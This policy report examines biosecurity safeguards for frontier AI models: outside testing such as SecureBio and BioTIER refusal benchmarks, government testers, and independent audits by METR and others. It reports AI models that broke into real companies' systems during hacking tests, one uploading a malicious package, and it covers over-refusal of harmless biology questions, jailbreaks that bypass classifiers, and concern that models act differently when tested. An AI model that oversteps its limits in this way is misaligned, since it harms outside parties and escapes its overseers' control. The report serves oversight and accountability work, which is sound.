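Doing experiments in-house may also remove an informal check, because an outside firm that makes a protein knows its sequence and can refuse a suspicious order. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that two such firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested proteins that Claude had designed for an earlier project. Anthropic still sends some of its work to outside partners, but it can now choose which experiments they see. Its models are also getting better at designing molecules. Deutscher reports that half of the 12 candidates Mythos 5.1 designed in one test succeeded, compared with a usual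 rate of 10% to 15%.

Other companies face the same problem even if they have no laboratory. OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities rather than its biological ones. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters affected contractors, not customers. An employee who wants to use an unrestricted model for virology should have to state a purpose and get approval from someone outside the project, much as a customer would. Auditors could later compare the approvals with the logs.

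### Security tests that reached real systems

Companies also use their most dangerous models in testing, often with some safeguards removed to find out what the models can do. They then rely on isolating the models from anything they could damage. In 2026, this isolation failed several times in tests of hacking ability.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during such tests. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they were doing, but it placed part of the blame on them, judging that they had discounted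 evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Since this happened at three large developers with experienced security staff, a smaller company should not assume that its tests are safe.

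None of these tests involved biology, but a similar mistake could happen in one that did. If a company accidentally connected a test like OpenAI's simulated laboratory to real equipment or a real DNA supplier, the model might start an actual experiment or place an actual order. The supplier might refuse a dangerous order, but the company should not depend on that. Someone outside the team running the test should check every connection before the test starts and have the authority to stop it.

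## Testing by outsiders before and after release

Most of what the public knows about these models comes from the companies that sell them. The main exception is outside testing, in which people who do not work for the developer examine the model and its safeguards, sometimes before release. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the virology questions OpenAI uses, also does outside testing. Its recent work on OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows what a tester gets to see.

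### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. SecureBio published its results on 2 December, so the public had access to the model for two weeks before they could read them.

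Someone testing only the finished product can see that it refuses a dangerous request, but often cannot tell which safeguard blocked the request. OpenAI therefore supplied several versions of the same underlying model. Some had all the safeguards that ordinary users face. Others had the biological classifiers switched off, which left only the refusals the model had learned in training. One version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither protection, and OpenAI never released it. Testing that version shows roughly what the model could do for someone who stole the weights and stripped out the safeguards.

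SecureBio ran benchmarks of biological knowledge, gave the model longer tasks to complete on its own, measured what it refused, and had virologists question it. With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61% on a virology test for which the expert baseline is 21.6%. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's ability rather than the help a user would get. In another test, the railfree version had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. Its versions achieved 78% to 107% of the originals' performance. Withholding a design tool may therefore provide less protection than its developer expects if the developer publishes a detailed paper about it.

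SecureBio had four days before its first findings were due. It had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for one week in April. A trial like the eight-week laboratory study with novices could not fit into such a schedule. Testers have to rely mostly on benchmarks they prepared in advance, and have little time to follow up a surprising result.

### The missing refusals

SecureBio got one surprising result, in a test area related to the screening of DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this area even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused.

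| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version with classifiers off | Yes | No | 2.1% |
| Updated version with classifiers off | Yes | No | 100% |
| Versions with full safeguards | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Railfree | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. The first version would have given an ordinary user no extra help, because the classifiers still blocked every request. But SecureBio points out that attackers can sometimes get past classifiers with a jailbreak, and that companies may switch them off for trusted customers. GPT-Rosalind's customers already use a model with no classifiers blocking its answers in real time, so a similar fault in that model would be much more serious.

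SecureBio noticed the fault because it had run the same test on earlier models, and OpenAI corrected it before the launch. This success for outside testing depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had supplied only the finished product, SecureBio would have seen a perfect score and found nothing wrong. No rule required OpenAI to provide the other versions or to fix the fault.

The updated version's perfect score also leaves it unclear whether OpenAI restored the model's general caution or just trained it to refuse requests much like those in the test. New questions that OpenAI had no chance to prepare for would help to settle this, but SecureBio had only a week between receiving the updated version and delivering its final report.

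Customers also have to trust OpenAI that the model they use is the one SecureBio tested. The 6 November versions were candidates for launch, and OpenAI could have changed the model or its classifiers in the 11 days before launch. A tester could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and classifiers, and an inspector could later check that the company was running the same files. Inspectors would need to repeat the check because companies update their safeguards after release.

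### Who pays and what the public may read

Under its published principles for this work, SecureBio asks some companies to pay for testing, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies. Payment never depends on the result. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own public report, which the developer sees before publication. The developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but cannot require it to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds anything that might help an attacker and promises to say whether the omission affects its conclusions.

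It also tries to prevent companies from preparing for the test. It keeps some questions entirely private, doesn't give developers the answers to the others, and reports only overall scores, so a company cannot see which questions its model got wrong. Developers may not train on any of the material.

These are sensible rules, though SecureBio applies them to itself and helped to write the industry standard they build on. The need for access may also put more pressure on testers than money does. A tester that embarrasses a developer might not get the next model, and it cannot do this work without early access. SecureBio did publish the 2.1% figure, which was unflattering to OpenAI. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings.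 The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains more broadly that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose.

### BioTIER

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without an invitation. SecureBio does this with BioTIER, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, in three groups (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

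| Group | Prompts | Contents | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of topics with the highest risk | Refuse all general users and ordinary researchers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Always answer |

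The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model. If the developer's filter stopped the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that supplied it with a warning counted as an answer, while one that gave only general background counted as a refusal.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* scores models' answers to dangerous questions without checking whether the answers are correct. An old model that replies with nonsense scores as badly as a strong model that replies accurately, so a low score is most worrying when the model also does well on tests of ability. Each prompt is also a single message, whereas a determined attacker would rephrase it and keep trying. The paper lists resistance to jailbreaks among its planned tests.

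### Blocking too much and too little

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers, treating every user as a member of the public. Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model with published weights refused fewer than half of these prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

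Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless questions than any other model tested. It answered only 76.3% of the 144, refusing about 34. Most of the refused questions were close to a dangerous subject, and the researchers had deliberately included many of that kind. A student asking about ordinary biology would have been refused far less often than one time in four.

Better targeting can lead to more refusals of dangerous prompts without more refusals of harmless ones, at least for a model that starts out fairly permissive. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts in its first test and 73.5% in a repeat on 2 July 2026, while its results on harmless prompts barely changed. Google had apparently added a filter outside the model before the repeat.

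BioTIER also found a mistake that most developers share. For each of the four strictest models, all from Anthropic, a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the wrong answers to dangerous prompts. The researchers do not name the theme, for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A company that tests its model against its own idea of what is dangerous would probably miss this mistake, because the same idea shaped the safeguard.

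The comparison also shows that someone blocked by one company could easily get an answer from another's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Those answers may be worse than a stronger model's.

A single score can hide which kinds of prompts a model refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that general model 66% on the high-risk prompts and 99% on the safe ones. A specialist model that refused all 249 prompts in the most dangerous group, but correctly answered all 149 in the dual-use group for a verified researcher, would score 62.6% on the combined set. It might look slightly less safe than a general model that had answered some of the most dangerous prompts. Buyers and regulators would need separate scores for each group to tell the two models apart.

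A model's ranking can also mislead, because it depends on which other models are included. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use prompts and came second among 13 models. At least 15 of the models that Marshall and colleagues had tested earlier that year refused a higher percentage.

Results also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests on four models in July, within weeks of the first results, and only Claude Opus 4.8 was stable. GPT-5.5 had dropped from 67.2% to 52.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker of refusal rates, which is useful because companies can change their safeguards without releasing a new model.

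### Government testers in the United States

The US government tests AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026. In May, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, so government testers can get much the same access as SecureBio.

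All of this is formally voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, which asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing them to other trusted partners. As the legal news site Mondaq explains, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. CAISI therefore cannot forbid a release, whatever its tests show.

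Other parts of the government have found ways to do so. Also in June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to end public access to its Fable and Mythos models, which the Center for American Progress regards as de facto licensing. According to SecureBio, officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them. Officials shared their concerns in informal talks, so outsiders could not see the evidence or judge whether it justified the decision.

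The public now learns very little from the government's own tests. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the government's AI-testing centre to pause its public reports. The centre was still not publishing in November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or mute unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

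The rules for the testing are also secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Conner also found it unclear whether the framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments.

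### The UK's AI Security Institute

The answer to Conner's question could matter a great deal to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has far more money than CAISSI, but it also depends on companies voluntarily giving it their models. It can warn ministers and developers about a problem, but it cannot stop a release.

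In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model twice in a month. AISI still had some access to OpenAI's models, because its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives results for them with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. AISI published these results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so they don't show that it had the model before release.

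That work concerned hacking. In September, OpenAI also reported that AISI had tested whether GPT-6 Astra behaves as its developer intends (its alignment) and how easily people can monitor it. Such results are valuable, but they provide little evidence about whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. When a company announces that a government institute has tested its model, it should therefore also say what the institute tested it for.

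### A common standard for safeguards

Without an agreed way to report results, a company can publish its most flattering figure and leave out the rest. Sudarshan and Righetti proposed a remedy in June 2026, in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from a research organisation that studies AI governance. They make seven recommendations to developers:

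1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each kind of biological risk and for harmless prompts blocked by mistake.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each main way of offering the model.
4. Specify how the safeguards must strengthen as the model's uplift increases, even within one capability tier.
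5. Explain how new findings lead to a reassessment.
6. Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever such access loosens the model's restrictions.

The first recommendation would have required Anthropic, when it announced an 85% fall in blocked biology questions, to also say how many dangerous questions the new classifier missed. The third would require separate results for Fable and Mythos, even though they share a model, and for each tier of GPT-Rosalind.

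Sudarshan and Righetti recognise that the recommendations leave a large gap. Current tests mostly examine how a model responds, and give little evidence about who can get an account or whether anyone notices misuse. The report outlines questions that testers could ask about those other safeguards, and suggests combining the answers into "safeguard levels" that indicate which kinds of attacker a company could stop. A combined level would be easy for a customer to understand, but it could hide a serious weakness if good results in one area made up for bad ones in another. For example, someone who has passed strict vetting could still take advantage of weak monitoring.

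### GPT-Rosalind and Mythos

Nobody appears to have published an outside test of GPT-Rosalind, or of Mythos's biology safeguards under trusted access. Customers of these models face the fewest restrictions, so the lack of outside tests matters more than it would for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI describes its access rules and safeguards in its October document on GPT-Rosalind-6, but that is the company's own account.

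Tests of related models can only partly replace tests of the models themselves. SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 in April, before OpenAI trained it further to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The two models have similar scores on most of OpenAI's biology tests, so SecureBio's findings about GPT-5.5's knowledge probably apply to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 too, but its findings about refusals do not, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse less. Similarly, people could learn something about Mythos from a test of Fable's underlying abilities, but not from a test of Fable's classifiers.

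A proper test of GPT-Rosalind would start with an account like the one Larkfield Vaccines might get. The tester could run BioTIER under the policy for verified researchers, and check that the model answered the dual-use questions but still refused the most dangerous ones. The tester would also have to check whether OpenAI's monitoring works, since OpenAI relies on it to catch approved customers who misuse the model. Over several weeks, the tester could ask questions less and less related to the approved project, without the staff who review alarms knowing it was a test. OpenAI's management would have to agree to this in advance, and the test would need limits on what the model was allowed to reveal. Afterwards, the tester could publish how many days OpenAI took to ask for an explanation, without disclosing the questions.

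## Auditing the company and not only the model

A tester could put GPT-Rosalind through that whole examination, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether OpenAI's staff had read Larkfield's application properly, whether a sales manager had overruled them, or how many alarms nobody had opened. To find out, someone has to read the company's records and question its employees. In an audit, an independent party does this and compares the company's records, staff, security and decisions with its claims.

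Preparing for an audit can expose mistakes before the auditor reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three of the four break-ins by its Claude models. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Anthropic noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

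### From a claim to a finding

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it said the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. An auditor checking that claim would first have to agree with the company on the scope, including which products to cover and how often the classifier must trigger to count as "generally". A narrow scope can make a true finding misleading. For example, an auditor who looked only at customers' conversations would have approved Anthropic's biological weapons filters during the eleven months they were off for contractors.

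The auditor then needs access to both versions of the classifier, the harmful test questions, the results, and the people who approved the change. Files selected by the company are much less useful than a complete list from which the auditor can choose. The auditor would rerun the company's test, add new questions, and compare the date of the test results with the date of the approval. If the results are dated later, someone approved the classifier without seeing them.

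The finding should give the miss rate and how certain the auditor is of it. After publication, the auditor has to check whether the company fixed what was wrong. METR did some of this in the spring of 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It explained the differences and promised another update if Anthropic's revisions affected its opinion.

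### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: models that act against their developer's intentions, AI that speeds up research too much, and people who use models to make chemical or biological weapons. METR reviewed the sections on the first two. Neither review covered biology, but the two are the best public examples of outsiders checking an AI company's account of its risks.

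The October review dealt with misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without interviews or raw data, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Even with this limited access, they saw examples left out of the public version that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

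METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

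The main public evidence for this is an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that figure.

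Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports may be more useful to a future auditor than the company's estimate of how much AI sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the company believed it was to the factor-of-two threshold.

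METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In October, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

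An auditor of biological safeguards could do the same with a claim such as "our tests show that the model is not Critical", checking it against the test results, the internal drafts and what the people who ran the tests remember. If "probably not Critical" in an early draft became "not Critical" in the published version, the auditor should ask who removed the "probably" and why. The audit team would need virologists as well as AI specialists, and would probably have to see customers' files, which METR did not need for its work on research speed.

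### Redactions and secrets

Readers of METR's November assessment have to take much of it on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic told them that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further.

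Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since a description of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR reduced this problem by publishing its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of unseen evidence the conclusions rest on.

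The terms had also improved. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. A veto is dangerous even if the company never uses it, because readers would not hear about a review the company had blocked.

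A biology audit would contain some secrets that could help an attacker, such as a list of the harmful questions that a classifier misses, and others that could help only a competitor, such as the name of a drug company's new target. The published report should identify which kind of secret each redaction covers. A company should not decide alone that a finding is too dangerous to publish, because a dangerous finding will usually embarrass it too. If the auditor disagreed, a government biosecurity official could read the passage and decide. The auditor can also assess the redactions, as METR did in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

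Someone with more power than an auditor could read the withheld evidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee would come much closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than the readers of a redacted web page do if it could demand the full report, question executives about it in private and then pass laws.

To protect its secrets during the audit, the company can let auditors read the most sensitive files only on its own computers, in a room where anything taken out is checked first. It can also hide customers' names until the auditor needs one. The auditor needs good security too, because knowing the weaknesses of several AI companies makes it an attractive target. METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal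 data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can be anything from reading one document to years of inspection, so a company could commission a superficial check and advertise it as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to prevent this. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote frontier AI auditing.

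Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on what the company says. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers to start with level 1 and the most advanced of them to move to level 2 soon.

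For a scheme like GPT-Rosalind's, the levels might work as follows. The details are an illustration and do not come from the proposal.

| Level | Access the auditor would need | Question the audit could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, the internal vetting rules and a selection of files, for a few weeks | Are the rules sensible, and do they match what the company has published? |
| 2 | A complete list of applications, files of the auditor's choice and private interviews with reviewers | Did the staff follow the rules? |
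| 3 | Lasting access to databases and logs, with visits at short notice | Do the staff still follow the rules when no audit is due, and has anyone altered the records? |
| 4 | Permanent technical checks that the company cannot switch off, including on the computers that run the model | Is the company hiding customers or a second version of the model? |

METR's November assessment resembles level 2 in its access to data and staff, though it covered only one question. METR has acknowledged that the methods used in its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. It has also declined in the past to call its work auditing.

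For biology, an audit seems to need at least level 2 to justify much confidence in a vetting scheme, because at level 1 the company could pick its 20 best files to show the auditor. Levels 3 and 4 matter more if the danger is deliberate deception, but they require methods that are still immature.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees only what the company has written down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic calls this embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. They should also check whether the company keeps its safety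 commitments, and report incidents.

Anthropic's first partner in this is the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Many details are unsettled, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

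METR joined in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and a workspace in its offices, but that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator. If SecureBio could examine the vetting files and alarm logs as well as the models, Anthropic would have something close to a biology audit.

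An embedded evaluator might have noticed within days that the weapons filters did not cover contractors, because engineers discuss such gaps in meetings and messages long before anyone writes a report. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see problems as the staff do. To limit this, evaluators could serve for a fixed period and report to someone who works elsewhere.

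Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that ties like these could disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

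METR has published unflattering findings, which suggests that friendship has not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access over a critical report, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor for writing one. A company could make dismissal harder by signing a contract for several years and agreeing that an evaluator who loses access may publish the reason.

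### When the client pays the auditor

METR funds its work through donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better if it existed.

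Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic and is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it helps clients adopt Claude, so it benefits when the public believes that Claude is safe. Faculty had worked on AI safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic before Accenture announced its purchase, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). This gives it relevant experience, but it also means that Anthropic was already its client.

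The best evidence on whether such conflicts matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to submit yearly reports from an outside auditor, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Of 473 plants, 240 were randomly chosen to keep the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

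Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

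This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. But the experiment introduced the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A consultancy with a global reputation may also have more to lose from a false report than a small environmental auditor in Gujarat did. However, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen also had a global reputation when it approved Enron's accounts.

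### Few firms and few auditors

Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and few organisations are qualified to audit them. With only three auditors, a yearly lottery would give a company the same one about every third year, so each auditor would know it would soon need that company's cooperation again. Some auditors would also have to drop out of the lottery because they sell other services to the company.

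Central payment is easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue. An independent board could then hire the auditors, set their fees before the work begins and pay them regardless of their findings, so that no company could reward a favourable report. Smaller developers of biological design tools would need to contribute less, or the cost might drive them out of the field.

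The repeated measurements may be the most useful part of the Gujarat scheme. An engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe. Nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack that way, but auditors can verify many smaller facts, such as whether a customer had a biosafety committee or how long an alarm went unread. A second team could recheck a random tenth of these facts, and the board could publish each auditor's error rate. Auditors would then have a reason to be accurate even if the companies preferred leniency.

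One advantage of a small field is that the same people can compare all the major companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In a similar exercise for biology, auditors could ask each developer for the same figures on refusals, approvals and missed alarms, and a company that declined would stand out.

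The auditors in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could punish plants. The plants presumably cleaned up because an honest report could get them punished, so better auditors might achieve much less where nobody acts on what they find.

### The same model on the server

The model an auditor examines may have stronger safeguards than the one customers use, even if nobody intends to deceive. The company might compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, update a classifier, or change a setting for one large customer. Two versions of one model can differ greatly. For example, the first test version of GPT-6.2 Astra was missing refusals.

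Matching digital fingerprints of the weights, classifiers and account settings would prove that the company still has the same files, but not that its servers are running them. Some modern chips can help by signing a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can then check the statement without seeing the weights. But a company may run a model on thousands of chips, and the auditor would need to know that the list of chips was complete.

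The auditor can also compare behaviour by sending the same questions to the service, through accounts that look like ordinary customers', and to a reference copy that matches the fingerprints. A model's output is normally partly random, so single answers will differ even when the weights are identical. But over many questions, the two should refuse equally often and give similar probabilities to each possible next word.

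If the company used a different model for 5% of requests, and a comparison could identify that model from one answer, an auditor who sent 60 requests at random times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from it. If the company used the other model for only one customer, the auditor would probably find nothing without testing that customer's account. The auditor's accounts must also be hard to recognise, because a company could behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

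### An audit of a trusted-access scheme

An audit of OpenAI's scheme for GPT-Rosalind could start with a list of all applications. The auditor would check that the list was complete by comparing it with the invoices and with the accounts that can use the model. An account that appears in the billing system but has no application file would be a serious finding in itself.

The auditor would then pick approvals and refusals at random, with extra cases from groups where mistakes seem most likely, such as very large customers and small foreign laboratories. Two virologists could read each file and make their own decision without knowing OpenAI's. If they would have refused a company that OpenAI approved, the auditor would ask the original reviewer to explain the approval, and could also check whether the sales team had contacted that reviewer.

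If the auditor checked 300 random approvals and found no mistakes, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals were mistaken. If it checked only 60 and found none, it could rule out only an error rate above 5% with the same confidence. An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 30 unsuitable customers among 3,000. No sample of this size would reveal one malicious employee among tens of thousands of users.

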